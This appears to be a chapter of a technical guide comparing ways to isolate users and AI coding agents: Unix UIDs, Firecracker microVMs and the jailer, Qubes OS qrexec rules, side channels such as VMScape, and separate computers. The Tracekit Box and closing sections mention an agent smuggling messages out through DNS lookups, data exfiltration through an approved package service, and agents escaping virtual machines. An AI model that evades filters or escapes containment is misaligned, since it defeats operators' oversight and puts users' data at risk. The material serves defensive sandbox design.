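A broker can impersonate callers without being root. If one process relays everyone's requests to the mail service, the kernel reports that process's UID each time, because that process makes the call. The Android Open Source Project gives the example of a camera app that calls the camera server, which in turn calls the software for the camera hardware. That software receives the server's UID, not the app's, so it can get information about the app only from the server.

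The final service then has to trust the relay completely or require proof that the relay can't produce alone. In Agyn, services behind the gateway accept the agent's identity from the gateway, so a compromised gateway could attribute a request to any agent. Whoever controls certificate issuance could do the same by creating a new certificate. polkit depended on the D-Bus broker in the same way, and calls between virtual machines depend on whatever carries them.

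For the expenses application, the safest arrangement is for each user's process to switch to that user's UID and then connect directly to the mail service. If the original web server relayed the requests instead, the kernel would report UID 1100 to the mail service for Ann, Bo and Cy alike, and the mail service would again have to rely on whichever name the generated code put in the message.

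## A virtual machine for each user: Firecracker

User IDs, chroot jails and Binder's caller checks can all fail if hostile code exploits a flaw in the kernel that every user shares. In a virtual machine, Ann's code has its own kernel, so taking over that kernel doesn't give it access to anything of Bo's. Firecracker, a free program that Amazon Web Services (AWS) released in late 2018, makes virtual machines small enough to start one for each user or job.

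### How the processor keeps two guests apart

The system inside a virtual machine is called the *guest*, and the one on the real computer is called the *host*. On a Linux host, the hypervisor is KVM, a part of the kernel that uses the processor's virtualisation features. A separate program, the *virtual machine monitor* (VMM), starts the virtual machine and imitates its devices. Firecracker is a VMM, and each virtual machine has its own Firecracker process.

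An ordinary kernel gives every process its own memory addresses, and the processor uses the kernel's tables to translate them into places in real memory. In a virtual machine the processor translates twice. The guest's kernel controls the first set of tables and the host controls the second. Suppose Ann and Bo each have a virtual machine, and a program in each uses page 12 of its memory (a page is a small block, usually 4 kB):

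| | Program's page | Guest kernel translates to | Host's table translates to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's virtual machine | 12 | 100 | 5,000 |
| Bo's virtual machine | 12 | 100 | 9,000 |

Ann's guest kernel can replace the 100 with any other number. The processor then looks up that number in the host's table for Ann's virtual machine, and no entry in that table leads to page 9,000. Hostile code therefore cannot address Bo's memory even if it becomes root in Ann's guest or replaces the guest kernel, whereas code that becomes root in a chroot jail can leave the jail.

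The guest has no direct access to the disk either. When a program in Ann's guest opens receipt 416, the following happens:

1. The guest kernel works out which blocks of its disk hold the file.
2. It puts a request for those blocks in a queue in the guest's memory and signals the simulated disk.
3. The processor interrupts the guest and passes control to KVM, which alerts Firecracker.
4. Firecracker reads the request and fetches the blocks from a file on the host that serves as Ann's disk.
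5. Firecracker copies the data into the guest's memory and signals that the read has finished.

Bo's disk is a different file, which Ann's Firecracker process never opens.

Both guests still share the processor, the memory chips, the physical disk and the host's kernel, which includes KVM. A flaw in KVM could give a guest control of the host. iximiuz Labs' online course *Running Firecracker Under the Jailer* is currently unavailable because it needs virtual machines that run inside other virtual machines, a feature the site turned off after a series of serious flaws in KVM and the Linux kernel. Shared processor caches can also leak information between guests, which is one argument for separate computers.

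### A short list of devices

AWS built Firecracker for Lambda, a service that runs customers' code whenever a request arrives. Lambda originally gave each customer a virtual machine and used containers to separate that customer's programs. According to *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020), the containers were unsatisfactory because their security came mainly from blocking system calls, and every blocked call could break somebody's program. A typical Ubuntu installation of 2015 needed 224 different system calls. A virtual machine's guest kernel can offer every system call because the host doesn't trust that kernel.

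The simulated devices then become the main target. QEMU, the VMM that most Linux systems used with KVM, had more than 1.4 million lines of code and over 40 devices, and a mistake in any of them might let a guest take over the VMM. In 2020, Firecracker had four kinds of device: a network card, a disk, a serial port and part of a keyboard controller. It had about 50,000 lines of code, fewer than 50 of them for the keyboard controller, and was written in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. It had no USB, graphics or BIOS, and could not start Windows.

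The team also gave guests a simulated disk instead of access to a directory on the host. Sharing a directory would have let guests send requests to the host's file-system code, which is large and complex. With a simulated disk, the file-system code runs in the guest's own kernel, and Firecracker handles only numbered blocks.

This small VMM relies on a much larger host. KVM added another 120,000 lines of code, and Firecracker uses Linux to schedule processors, manage memory and handle disk and network traffic. Agache and colleagues accept that this enlarges the trusted computing base. To justify it, they cite a study that found only 3% of kernel bugs in frequently used code. They add that a VMM mostly uses that code, though they base this on their own experience rather than a measurement.

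### The jailer and the start of a microVM

A virtual machine with so few devices is called a *microVM*. In production, a companion program, the *jailer*, starts Firecracker and restricts it before the guest runs. A blog post, *The jailer* (2021), lists its first steps, and Firecracker's manual describes the change of user ID. For Ann's microVM, the whole sequence goes like this:

1. A control service starts the jailer with a name for the microVM and an unused UID, say 6001.
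2. The jailer checks the name and all paths, and closes any files it has inherited apart from standard input, output and error.
3. It creates a directory for this microVM and makes it the root directory with chroot. It can also give Firecracker a separate process list and network.
4. It switches to UID 6001 and starts Firecracker.
5. Firecracker opens a Unix socket for instructions. Through this socket the control service sets the memory size, the number of processors, the guest kernel and the disk.
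6. On the command to start, Firecracker loads the guest kernel directly into memory, and the kernel starts the guest's first process.

Before the guest boots, a seccomp filter also limits Firecracker to 24 system calls, whose arguments it checks, and to 30 device-control operations. The arrangement resembles OpenSSH's split into a privileged monitor and a jailed child.

Suppose hostile code in Ann's guest exploits a bug in Firecracker's disk code to take control of the Firecracker process. It has escaped the virtual machine, but it is now a host process with UID 6001 in a jail that contains Firecracker, a few device and control files, and Ann's disk. Bo's disk is outside the jail and belongs to UID 6002. To reach it, the code would have to exploit a second bug, in the host kernel, through the few system calls the filter allows.

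An attack through a simulated device therefore has to defeat both the VMM and the jailer's limits. The jailer doesn't stop an attack on KVM, because KVM is part of the host kernel and the jailer restricts only the Firecracker process. The jailer also provides less protection if an operator gives every microVM the same UID, because file permissions would then no longer protect Bo's disk from Ann's Firecracker process.

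### CVE-2026-1386: a flaw in the jailer

The jailer starts as root, so a mistake in it can do more damage than one in Firecracker. Hyper, a tool for running Firecracker microVMs, uses a setuid helper to regain root just before it starts the jailer.

AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026), a security bulletin of 23 January, reports such a mistake. In some circumstances, a user with access to the host and to the directories that the jailer prepares could use a symbolic link (a file that redirects programs to another path) to overwrite any file on the host. AWS's own services were not affected because AWS restricts access to both. Versions 1.14.1 and 1.13.2 fix the flaw, which affected version 1.14.0 and all versions up to 1.13.1. For operators who can't upgrade, AWS recommends that a trusted user own the jailer's directory, with permissions set to 700.

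OpenSSH's ownership rule for chroot jails guards against the same danger, but OpenSSH checks the ownership itself, while AWS's workaround relies on the operator to set it correctly.

Code inside Ann's guest could not have used this flaw on its own, because it has no access to the host's directories. A generated script that Cy ran directly on the host might have used it if he had access to the jailer's directories. Running Firecracker without the jailer would have avoided the flaw but removed the second barrier against every guest.

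Hyper limits the requests an unprivileged program can make to the root helper. The program supplies the microVM's name, its UID and group, resource limits and the name of the control socket. The helper reads the locations of Firecracker and the jails from a trusted configuration file.

### What a microVM cost in 2020

AWS's team reported that Firecracker starts running the customer's code in less than 125 milliseconds, uses less than 5 MB of extra memory for each microVM, and can create up to 150 microVMs per second on one host. They tested version 0.20.0 on a rented server with two Intel Xeon Platinum 8175M processors (48 cores in total), 384 GB of memory and fast local disks.

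The boot tests used microVMs with one virtual processor, 256 MB of memory, no network and a first process that only reported that it had started. In 500 consecutive boots, a preconfigured Firecracker process took about half as long as QEMU. With 50 microVMs starting at once, 99% of the boots finished within 146 milliseconds. These conditions were favourable, since a network card added about 20 milliseconds and Ubuntu's standard kernel, which looks for hardware that Firecracker lacks, added 900 milliseconds.

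| Measurement (2020) | Firecracker | QEMU | Directly on the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra memory per virtual machine | about 3 MB | about 131 MB | none |
| Receiving data, one connection | 15.6 Gb/s | 23.8 Gb/s | 44.1 Gb/s |
| Sending data, one connection | 14.2 Gb/s | 20.4 Gb/s | 44.1 Gb/s |

The extra 3 MB is the VMM's own memory. The guest's kernel and programs use the 256 MB or more that the operator assigns. With many users, this assigned memory adds up to far more than the VMMs' own.

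Disk performance was the weakest result. On a microVM with two virtual processors and 512 MB of memory, Firecracker performed about 13,000 random 4 kB reads per second, whereas the hardware could do more than 340,000. Firecracker handled disk requests one at a time. It also didn't force written data onto the physical disk when the guest requested it, so write speeds were good but a crash could lose data. The team expected to fix both problems. For an expenses application, 13,000 reads per second would be ample, but a crash could have lost a receipt.

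Lambda kept some microVMs already booted on each server because a 125-millisecond boot was too slow when a customer was waiting. The number of spares a server needs is the rate of new requests multiplied by the time to create a microVM. At eight requests per second and 0.125 seconds per microVM, a server needs one spare.

### Snapshots and current start-up times

Operators can also avoid the boot by restoring a *snapshot*, a saved copy of a running virtual machine. According to Firecracker's manual, a snapshot contains the guest's memory and the state of its simulated devices, but open network connections may not survive the restore. *Aquifer* (2026), which proposes faster storage for snapshots, calls them the main remedy for slow starts. Each new microVM needs its own virtual processors, devices and memory layout, so the host can't copy a running one as efficiently as Linux copies an ordinary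 process.

The host can resume the guest before loading all of its memory. *Linux Page Faults, mmap, and userfaultfd* (2026) explains how the host can supply pages as the guest uses them. The guest resumes sooner but pauses whenever it needs a page that is still on disk.

*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed current measurements. The researchers replayed the work of coding agents that try a repair, go back to an earlier state and try another, which requires saving and restoring the whole environment dozens of times. They used a server with 96 cores and a fast solid-state disk.

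| System | Average time to save | Average time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| Firecracker's incremental snapshots, plus disk snapshots | 648 ms | 2,568 ms |
| E2B, a sandbox service built on Firecracker | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| CubeSandbox, another virtual-machine sandbox | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| DeltaBox | 11 ms | 1.9 ms |

Firecracker's restore was slow here because the test setup had to merge a chain of saved changes. Dong and colleagues report that restoring a Firecracker snapshot generally takes 120 to 700 milliseconds. Restoring a current microVM can therefore take longer than the 2020 kernel boot, but it also brings back a loaded application, which the boot test left out. With E2B, waiting for the agent program to respond after the virtual machine resumed took up 61% of the restore time.

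DeltaBox is so much faster because it restores processes and files inside a virtual machine that keeps running. All attempts at one task share that machine and its kernel. This suits one agent trying several repairs for Cy, but switching between Ann and Bo this way would put them back on a shared kernel.

Using a smaller guest operating system can also save time. *Nanvix* (2026) replaces Linux in the guest with a specialised system and reports startup about a hundred times faster than Firecracker booting Linux. The measured time includes setting up network devices and starting the application.

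Snapshots can also carry data from one user to another. A snapshot holds the guest's entire memory, so one taken after Ann has logged in contains her session and any receipts she has opened. If the control service restored that snapshot for Bo, he would get her session and those receipts. A snapshot used for more than one user has to come from a guest that has never held any user's data.

### Services that give each agent a microVM

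Several companies now sell microVMs for AI agents. According to *Tide* (2026), Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's service for hosting agents, and E2B both give each agent its own microVM. It contains the agent's files, the programs the agent starts, and the *harness*, which sends requests to the language model and carries out the commands it returns. Fly.io, a hosting company, offers sandboxes called Sprites. The company's guide *What Is a Firecracker microVM?* recommends Firecracker for such work and gives its start-up time as under one second.

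The host can still run out of memory if it starts too many microVMs. *TenonAgent* (2026) tested agents in Firecracker microVMs on hosts limited to 8, 12 and 16 GB of memory, and its simplest baseline completed only 20% to 70% of attempts. The paper's own system takes memory back from microVMs whose agents are waiting for a model's reply.

An operator also needs to know what gets its own microVM. In Lambda's 2020 design, each microVM ran one program for one customer. It handled requests one at a time for up to 12 hours, and the program's process stayed alive between them. Agache and colleagues illustrate this with a function whose counter rises from one request to the next. If the company ran its expenses application this way, Ann's request and then Bo's could reach the same process, and hostile code could keep Ann's receipt in memory until Bo's request arrived. Lambda protected the company,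 as an AWS customer, from other customers, but it did not separate the company's employees from each other.

Giving each agent its own microVM leaves a similar gap on a smaller scale. Any program the agent starts runs on the same kernel as the harness, which may hold an access key for the model provider.

### Tracekit Box: controlling every way out

*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a free tool that keeps such keys on the host. It runs each agent job in a Firecracker microVM without a network card. The guest can communicate only through *vsock*, a direct channel to the host, where a program answers. A separate program, the *signer*, must approve each command started from the host, each outside connection and each changed file, and it signs a record of its decisions.

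Suppose Cy has an agent repair the expenses application, and the agent needs a key for GitHub:

1. Tracekit Box copies the project into the microVM but leaves out common types of credential file. It puts a meaningless placeholder where the GitHub key would be.
2. The agent sends a request to GitHub with the placeholder in it. The request travels over vsock to a proxy on the host.
3. The proxy checks the destination against Cy's list, looks up the address itself, and refuses internal addresses. It then needs the signer's approval. A destination that isn't on the list also waits up to two minutes for a person to allow it.
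4. If the placeholder is in the permitted field of a request to GitHub, the proxy replaces it with the real key. If the proxy finds the placeholder anywhere else in traffic it can read, it blocks the request.
5. When the job ends, the agent's changes come back as a list of edits. The signer decides on every file before Tracekit Box writes any of them, and files that control automatic builds need Cy's explicit consent.

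Having the host look up addresses blocks a method that agents have already used. Ghosh cites OpenAI's September 2026 report of an agent that reached an outside chatbot by hiding messages in address lookups, which its network filter didn't cover. A guest without a network card can't make such lookups.

On 26 October 2026, all 13 end-to-end checks passed on a real machine with KVM in 28.5 seconds, including the time to download the guest's system files. One check confirmed that the guest had no network card. Others tested requests to a forbidden internal address and requests with the placeholder in the wrong field. Ghosh also used *fuzzing*, which feeds a program large numbers of malformed inputs, on 15 parts of the code. This revealed nine faults, all since fixed. The most serious could have sent a real key towards a site other than the approved one, while the signed record named only the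 approved site.

These were scripted checks with one typical case each. Nobody has yet put a capable agent in Tracekit Box and told it to escape, and Ghosh has not measured how much the proxy and signer slow an agent down.

The first version also runs Firecracker without the jailer, which Ghosh considers the most important missing protection. Firecracker runs under the same UID as the program that holds the real keys, and in every reported run the signer did too. If hostile code broke out through a flaw in Firecracker's devices, Firecracker's system-call filter would still restrict it, but no separate UID or chroot jail would isolate it from those programs.

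The proxy limits which sites the agent may contact but doesn't check what the agent sends them, so an approved site can pass data on. For example, Go's public package service fetches files from whatever address a package name contains, so an agent could use it to send parts of the project to a stranger. The signed record would list the connection to the package service but wouldn't show whether the agent's work was honest.

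### Ann and Bo in separate microVMs

Suppose the company gives Ann, Bo and Cy a microVM each, and the jailer runs their Firecracker processes under UIDs 6001, 6002 and 6003. Each guest has its own copy of the generated application. But if all three copies log in to one database under a shared account, Ann's copy can still read Bo's hotel bill from it, as in the UserFS example.

A short, human-reviewed receipts service on the host can prevent this if it can tell the guests apart. Firecracker connects each guest's vsock channel to a Unix socket on the host, so if every microVM has its own socket, the service can identify the caller by its socket. It can also check the UID of the Firecracker process at the other end, but it can't rely on UIDs from inside the guest, because a hostile guest kernel can report any number. A request from UID 6001 for receipt 417 fails because Ann is neither the owner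 nor the approver.

Cy's work requires some controlled sharing of data between the microVMs. Attaching Bo's disk to Cy's microVM would be a poor solution, because two kernels can't safely use an ordinary file system while one of them is writing to it. Cy's guest should instead request receipts from the same service, which allows him to read both employees' claims. As with UserFS, hostile code running for Cy could still leak Bo's hotel bill, here by copying its text into a comment on Ann's claim. The service can limit this leak by accepting only a receipt number and a yes or no, but Cy would then have to send comments some other way.

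| Ann's generated code tries to | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| become root in her guest and search its disk | finds only her own receipts | Bo's disk is not attached |
| get receipt 417 through the shared database account | receives it | the account may read every row |
| get receipt 417 from the receipts service | refused | the call comes from Ann's microVM |
| read a comment into which Cy's guest has copied Bo's bill | receives the text | Ann may read comments on her claim |

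The control service also connects all three microVMs. It logs people in, chooses the disk for each microVM and passes requests to the right one. If it attached Bo's disk to Ann's microVM or sent her browser to Bo's microVM, neither KVM nor the jailer would prevent it. It also reads replies from every guest, so a bug in how it handles malformed replies could let one guest attack the service that manages the others. Agache and colleagues single out the communication between guest and service in Lambda as important for security. Tracekit Box limits the size of each message from the guest and checks its format strictly.

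The control service doesn't need to run as root all the time. After the jailer starts Firecracker, the control socket belongs to the microVM's own UID. Hyper's root helper then transfers only that socket to the non-root account that runs the program managing the microVMs. An attacker who took over this program could still send commands to every microVM whose socket it holds. An attacker with root on the host could read every guest's disk file and memory directly, without using a socket.

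## Separate virtual machines or separate computers: Qubes OS

Joanna Rutkowska (2014) argued in *Software compartmentalization vs. physical separation* that one carefully divided computer can be safer for sensitive data than several separate computers, even though separate computers don't share a host and a hypervisor as microVMs on one server do. She founded Qubes OS, a free operating system that divides a personal computer into virtual machines, so she had a stake in the answer.

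### One computer divided by purpose

Qubes OS uses virtual machines to separate one person's activities, rather than different customers as Lambda does. Each virtual machine is called a *qube*, and the examples in Qubes OS's *Architecture* include "personal", "work", "shopping" and "bank". Programs from all the qubes appear on one desktop. The hypervisor, Xen, runs directly on the hardware, and an administrative virtual machine called *dom0* manages the qubes.

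Suppose Cy divides his laptop like this:

| Qube | Purpose | Network access |
|---|---|---|
| `mail` | reading and writing mail | mail server only |
| `claims` | approving expense claims | company server only |
| `agent` | running a coding agent | open |
| `keys` | holding private keys | none |
| `net` | operating the Wi-Fi and network cards | direct |
| `usb` | handling USB devices | none |

If a planted instruction takes over the coding agent, the agent can read everything in the `agent` qube but nothing in the `claims` qube. Programs in the same qube are not protected from each other in this way. Qubes OS's *Security design goals* explains that an attacker can compromise a faulty browser in a qube as easily as on ordinary Linux, and then has access to that qube's other programs.

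Network and USB devices have their own qubes, `net` and `usb`, because the code that handles them is complex and processes data from strangers. A processor feature called the *IOMMU* limits which memory a device can access, so Xen can safely give the network card to an unprivileged qube. Someone who takes over `net` can intercept Cy's traffic, but so could anyone on the same Wi-Fi network, and encryption protects against both. According to an early article on LWN, a Linux news site, dom0 contains no networking code.

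The network limits for `mail` and `claims` mainly guard against mistakes, such as opening a web browser in the wrong qube. Rutkowska warns against relying on Qubes OS's firewall to stop hostile code from sending data out.

Qubes share read-only system files from a *template*, so Cy can update them all at once and avoid the tedium of maintaining a separate copy of the operating system in each. Restarting a qube discards any changes that hostile code made to its system files, but the home directory survives, and hostile code there may start again. Cy can open a suspicious attachment in a *disposable* qube, whose files are all deleted when it shuts down.

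### One request from qube to qube

Cy still needs to move things between qubes. Qubes OS handles this with *qrexec*, which lets a program in one qube ask for a named service in another. Suppose the agent has written a summary that Cy wants in `claims`. Qubes OS's *Qrexec* and the system's other manuals describe the steps:

1. A program in `agent` requests the file-copying service, `qubes.Filecopy`, and names `claims` as the target.
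2. The request travels over a Xen channel to dom0, which has a separate process for each qube's requests and therefore knows that this one came from `agent`.
3. A policy program in dom0 receives the source, the intended target and the service. According to Qubes OS's *Qubes Policy Request Daemon*, it must answer with either "allow" or "deny".
4. The policy program goes through the rules in order and applies the first one that matches. If none matches, it refuses the request.
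5. The matching rule here has the action "ask", which is the setting for copying files in Qubes OS's *Default qrexec policy*. A window asks Cy to allow or refuse the copy.
6. Cy also chooses the target. As Qubes OS's *qrexec.policy* specifies, the window offers only targets that the rules permit. Unless a rule sets a default, none is preselected, even though the program named one.
7. If Cy agrees, the copying service starts in `claims` and receives the file. It can also read the source's name, which dom0 supplies and the source cannot change.

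dom0 identifies the caller here as the kernel does for Binder, but it identifies a whole qube. The mail program and a hostile attachment in `mail` have the same name and the same rights.

Rules can also depend on an argument, which makes them precise enough for single receipts. Suppose Cy tests the expenses application on this laptop, with the qubes `ann`, `bo` and `cy` for its users and `receipts` for the images. The columns below are the service, argument, source, target and action:

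```
expenses.Receipt  +416  ann  receipts  allow
expenses.Receipt  +417  bo   receipts  allow
expenses.Receipt  *     cy   receipts  allow
expenses.Receipt  *     *    *         deny
```

If `ann` requests receipt 417, the first line doesn't match the argument and the next two don't match the source, so the last line applies and dom0 refuses. If the last line came first, dom0 would refuse everybody. qrexec also guarantees that an argument contains no slashes or spaces, so the generated code can't use an argument to name a file in another directory.

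Writing a line for each of several thousand receipts would be impractical. A practical version would let all three qubes call the service, which would use the source name from dom0 and look up each receipt's owner and approver. A person would have to review that service, because a flaw in it could expose every receipt. Qubes OS's documentation warns that a vulnerability in any such service can be fatal to the system's security.

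Which services a policy allows matters as much as which qubes may call them. `qubes.VMShell` runs any command in the target, so permission to use it gives full control of the target. The default policy blocks `qubes.ConnectTCP`, which would otherwise let any qube connect to any network port in another. Setting everything to "ask" isn't safe either, because each extra question gives Cy another chance to click the wrong button. If a coding agent requested fifty copies a day, he would soon approve them without reading.

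### Rutkowska's comparison

Separate computers do not need a hypervisor to keep them apart. If two machines are not connected, Bo's receipt cannot pass from one to the other through a flaw in Xen, a mistake in a qrexec rule or a leak inside a processor. Almost nobody can check a hypervisor, but the owner can check most of the separation between two computers by looking at the cables.

Rutkowska objects that useful computers still have to exchange files and share networks, and the software for this becomes part of the trusted computing base. Her first example is Tor, a network that conceals where its users are. Some people run Tor on one computer and their browser on another, so that an attack on the browser can't reach the Tor process. But the Tor computer then exposes its network drivers, and programs such as the one that obtains a network address, to both the browser's computer and the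 local network. Carrying documents between the machines on a USB stick exposes still more code.

Virtual machines on one computer can use much simpler connections than separate computers can. Xen passes data between the virtual machines through shared memory, so a qube needs no Wi-Fi driver and no program to obtain a network address. Some networking code remains because existing applications expect a network, but Rutkowska noted that simple qrexec channels could replace most of that code.

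Her other example is her own work. She read mail in one qube and kept her encryption keys in a second qube, which decrypted messages on request without releasing the keys. Links from the mail opened in a web qube, and untrusted documents opened in disposable qubes. She also had a qube solely for administering her Twitter account. Few people would buy a separate computer for that task, and anyone who did would probably start using it for other things, which would weaken the separation.

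Rutkowska said she relied on experience and intuition to rate how hard each part would be to attack, because she knew of no way to measure it. She considered attacks on the processor's virtualisation features extremely difficult, and attacks on a hypervisor like Xen about as difficult as attacks on the core of Linux's networking code, or more so. She rated the extra programs that virtualisation systems use, such as those that imitate devices, as the easiest targets.

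Whether virtual machines or separate computers are safer depends heavily on the work. Cy's laptop must exchange mail, documents and web links all day, so small, controlled channels help him a lot. A computer that holds an archive and accepts one kind of request from one other machine exposes less, so the argument for virtual machines is weaker there. *Template:Software compartmentalization vs. physical separation*, a summary of the paper for users of Whonix (a system that routes traffic through Tor), likewise states only that physical isolation might be less secure in some cases, notably for specific desktop workflows.

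The two methods can also work together. Rutkowska's 2018 paper *Qubes Air*, listed on the *Resources* page of her company, Invisible Things Lab, is about generalising the Qubes design. HostingAdvice's *Security by Compartmentalization* describes plans to extend the system beyond a single machine.

### What only separate hardware removes

Two virtual machines on one computer share a processor and memory chips as well as the hypervisor. Because they share the processor, the work of one can affect how fast the other runs, which is a less obvious problem than a flaw in the hypervisor.

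A *side channel* reveals information through an effect of a computation, such as the time it takes, instead of through its result. Suppose Ann's and Bo's virtual machines share a processor *cache*, a small, fast memory for recently used data. When Bo's program loads something, it may push some of Ann's data out of the cache, and her next read of that data then takes slightly longer. By measuring many such delays, Ann can detect patterns, such as which steps Bo's encryption program took, and these may reveal part of his key.

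In a *covert channel*, programs on both sides cooperate. Hostile code in Bo's virtual machine could either slow the processor down or leave it alone, and code in Ann's could read the delays as ones and zeros. Rutkowska gives typical speeds of a few bits per second, sometimes tens. At ten bits per second, a one-megabyte photograph of Bo's hotel bill would take more than nine days to transfer, but the amount on the bill, which fits in about 20 bits, would take two seconds.

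Rutkowska considered covert channels irrelevant to most users, because an attacker must already control both virtual machines. They matter more for the expenses application. Ann and Bo run copies of the same generated code, so a hostile package would be in both virtual machines from the start.

She also thought side channels were less dangerous on a desktop than on a server. Most demonstrations relied on making a server repeat an encryption step many times, whereas a desktop user may need a private key only a few times a day. By that reasoning, the company's server is at greater risk than Cy's laptop. Separate computers don't share a cache, but they still have other side channels, such as the sounds and radio signals that researchers have studied. Picking those up usually requires equipment nearby.

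### VMScape and later results

In 2014 Rutkowska wrote that nobody had publicly broken the memory protection or the main virtualisation feature of Intel's or AMD's processors. Her confidence in the hardware has held up less well than her points about networks and USB. In September 2025 researchers at ETH Zurich published VMScape, an attack that allowed a guest to read the memory of its own VMM, QEMU, on the host. According to SecurityWeek's *VMScape*, they recovered a disk-encryption key from a system with default settings.

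The paper's abstract, which Semiconductor Engineering reproduces, lists AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 5 processors and Intel's Coffee Lake. The Linux kernel documentation's *VMSCAPE* has a longer list, which includes Intel's Skylake, Cascade Lake, and Alder Lake and newer, with some exceptions, as well as processors from the Chinese manufacturer Hygon.

The weakness is in the *branch predictor*, the part of a processor that uses past behaviour to guess which instructions will come next. Linux now clears the predictor after a guest runs and before QEMU continues. If QEMU has nothing to do before the guest runs again, Linux skips this step to save time. Many processors run two threads on each core at once, and full protection on these may require a further setting. An administrator can read the file `/sys/devices/system/cpu/vulnerabilities/vmscape` to see whether the protection is active.

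Clearing the predictor typically slows a system by about 1%, according to Linux Adictos' *VMScape Spectre-BTI*, a secondary report. Programs that use disks and networks heavily can slow down much more, with reported peaks of 51%, so an operator with a busy database should measure the effect on it. Intel's *More Information on VMSCAPE* (2025) confirms that existing protections can deal with the problem. Linux patches on Patchew (2025), an archive of proposed changes, describe a method with less overhead for Alder Lake and newer processors.

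VMScape did not let one guest read another guest's memory directly. If each microVM has its own host process, as with Firecracker, the memory at risk belongs to the process that serves the attacker's own guest. That process might hold a key the guest should never see, but it should not hold Bo's receipts. Qubes OS was unaffected because Xen runs the equivalent host programs in a separate virtual machine, usually dom0, and already cleared the branch predictor when switching between virtual machines.

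In August 2026, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published another attack, which lets an ordinary Linux program read the kernel's memory. It therefore threatens user IDs and chroot jails more directly than virtual machines. According to the security company Aviatrix, the attack concerns Intel and AMD processors, and the team demonstrated it on AMD's Zen 2.

AMD's SEV-SNP is supposed to keep even a server's operator from reading a virtual machine's memory. The Hacker News' *Side-Channel Attack* reports two attacks from November 2026 that let whoever controls the hypervisor read it. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels*, a response to an earlier report of side channels, says SEV-SNP isn't meant to prevent those side channels. AMD advises programmers to write encryption code whose timing doesn't depend on secret data.

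### Virtual machines and capable agents

*Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) reports that security researchers concluded in August 2026 that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is not enough to contain a cyber-capable AI agent.

One reply is that even a very capable agent needs a flaw or a configuration mistake to escape a virtual machine, and operators can reduce the number of both. *MID-021*, MITRE's guide to hardening virtual machines, recommends minimising the parts of the hypervisor that a guest can reach. Firecracker does this by leaving out most simulated devices. Installing patches promptly removes reported flaws, but not those the agent finds first. A virtual machine with fewer simulated devices probably has fewer of these undiscovered flaws.

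An agent on its own computer has no shared hypervisor to attack. But if that computer can reach the company's other machines over the network, the agent can look for flaws in their networking code and services instead. The separate computer helps most if it has no network route to those machines and exchanges only a few simple kinds of data with them.

### The price of a computer for each user

Rutkowska describes splitting up work as finely as Qubes OS does with separate machines as extremely difficult and costly, if it is possible at all. The cost per user has three main parts: the purchase, the time to set the machine up, and the work of maintaining it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a small computer costs $600, lasts four years and takes three hours to set up at $50 an hour. That comes to $750 over four years, or $187.50 a year:

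| People with their own computer | Purchase and set-up, per year |
|---|---|
| Ann, Bo and Cy | $562.50 |
| 50 employees | $9,375 |
| 200 employees | $37,500 |

Electricity, repairs and updates come on top, and each computer needs its own.

Most of this money would pay for time when the computers are idle. If Ann uses the expenses application for ten minutes in an eight-hour day, her computer is idle for about 98% of that day. If 200 employees each use it that much, an average of about four would be using it at any moment. One ordinary server could probably handle all 200 employees, even with a virtual machine for each.

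Cloud companies also rent *dedicated hosts*, physical servers reserved for one customer. A dedicated host keeps other companies' virtual machines off the hardware, but Ann's and Bo's virtual machines would still share a server unless their company rented one for each of them. These servers are usually large, so almost all of Ann's server would be idle.

Separate computers are easier to justify for a few important boundaries than for every user. The company could run its coding agent on one computer and the finished application on another. At the prices above, the extra computer would cost less than $200 a year, and an agent that escaped its virtual machine would still be on a different computer from the receipts.

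### Ann and Bo on separate computers

Suppose the company does give Ann and Bo a computer each, with its own copy of the generated application. Cy has a third, and all three get receipts from a fourth, which runs the short, human-reviewed receipts service. The table compares this with separate virtual machines on one server:

| Possible route from Ann's code to receipt 417 | Virtual machines on one server | Separate computers |
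|---|---|---|
| flaw in the hypervisor | possible | removed |
| shared memory or processor cache | possible | removed |
| flaw in another machine's network software | depends on how they connect | possible if Ann's computer can reach it |
| infected file on a USB stick | possible if both open it | possible if both open it |
| one database account for all users | possible | possible |
| error in the receipts service | possible | possible |

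A firewall that lets each computer contact only the receipts service would block most network access between Ann's computer and Bo's. The service would still be exposed to all three computers, and it would need to identify which one is calling. Each computer could have its own certificate, as agents do in Agyn, which the service could match to a user.

Anyone who administers both computers can read both employees' receipts. The company probably has one person or team for this, so the same administrator may manage both. If that administrator uses the same password or login key on both computers, whoever steals it can log in to both. With Qubes OS, whoever controls dom0 has equivalent power, because qrexec currently always allows service calls from there. Whoever can change a template can also put code in every qube that uses it.

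Many servers contain a small management computer with its own network connection. An administrator can use it to restart the server, watch its screen or reinstall its operating system remotely. The management computer works even when the server's main operating system is off, so the main operating system can't restrict it. If the management computers for Ann's and Bo's servers share a network and a password, anyone with that password can get from one server to the other. Some office computers have similar features.

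Other routes pass through services that both computers trust. An update server can install the same hostile package on each, and a backup service may store both employees' receipts under one account. If a login service misidentifies Ann as Bo, it would give her his certificate, and the receipts service would then send her the hotel bill.

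## What the six systems cost and who can cross each boundary

Ann's and Bo's code share the least hardware and software when they run on separate computers, but giving each a user ID takes almost no resources by comparison. The table below lists the resources each system uses. The measurements come from different machines over more than twenty years, so they are approximate and can't be used to rank the systems. A dash marks a missing measurement.

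| System | Start-up | Memory | Running cost | Administrative work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSH (2003, laptop) | at most 7 ms more per login | a second process per connection | transfers up to 0.3% slower | a root-owned jail for each user |
| UserFS (2010, desktop processor) | 0.022 ms per new UID | a process per request | 61 ms per wiki page instead of 45 ms | a custom kernel module and a login program |
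| jai | – (Sandlock, 2026 workstation: about 6 ms) | the agent's own processes | – | installation by root, then a choice of mode |
| Android's Binder | – | a process per app | – | a caller check in every service |
| Firecracker (2020, server) | under 125 ms to boot; 120–700 ms to restore a snapshot (2026) | about 3 MB, plus the guest's own memory | receives 15.6 Gb/s instead of 44.1 | guest systems, disks and a control service |
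| Qubes OS | – | a guest system per qube | – | templates and qrexec rules |
| Separate computers (assumed prices) | none while switched on | a whole computer | electricity and repairs | $187.50 per user per year for purchase and set-up, then updates |

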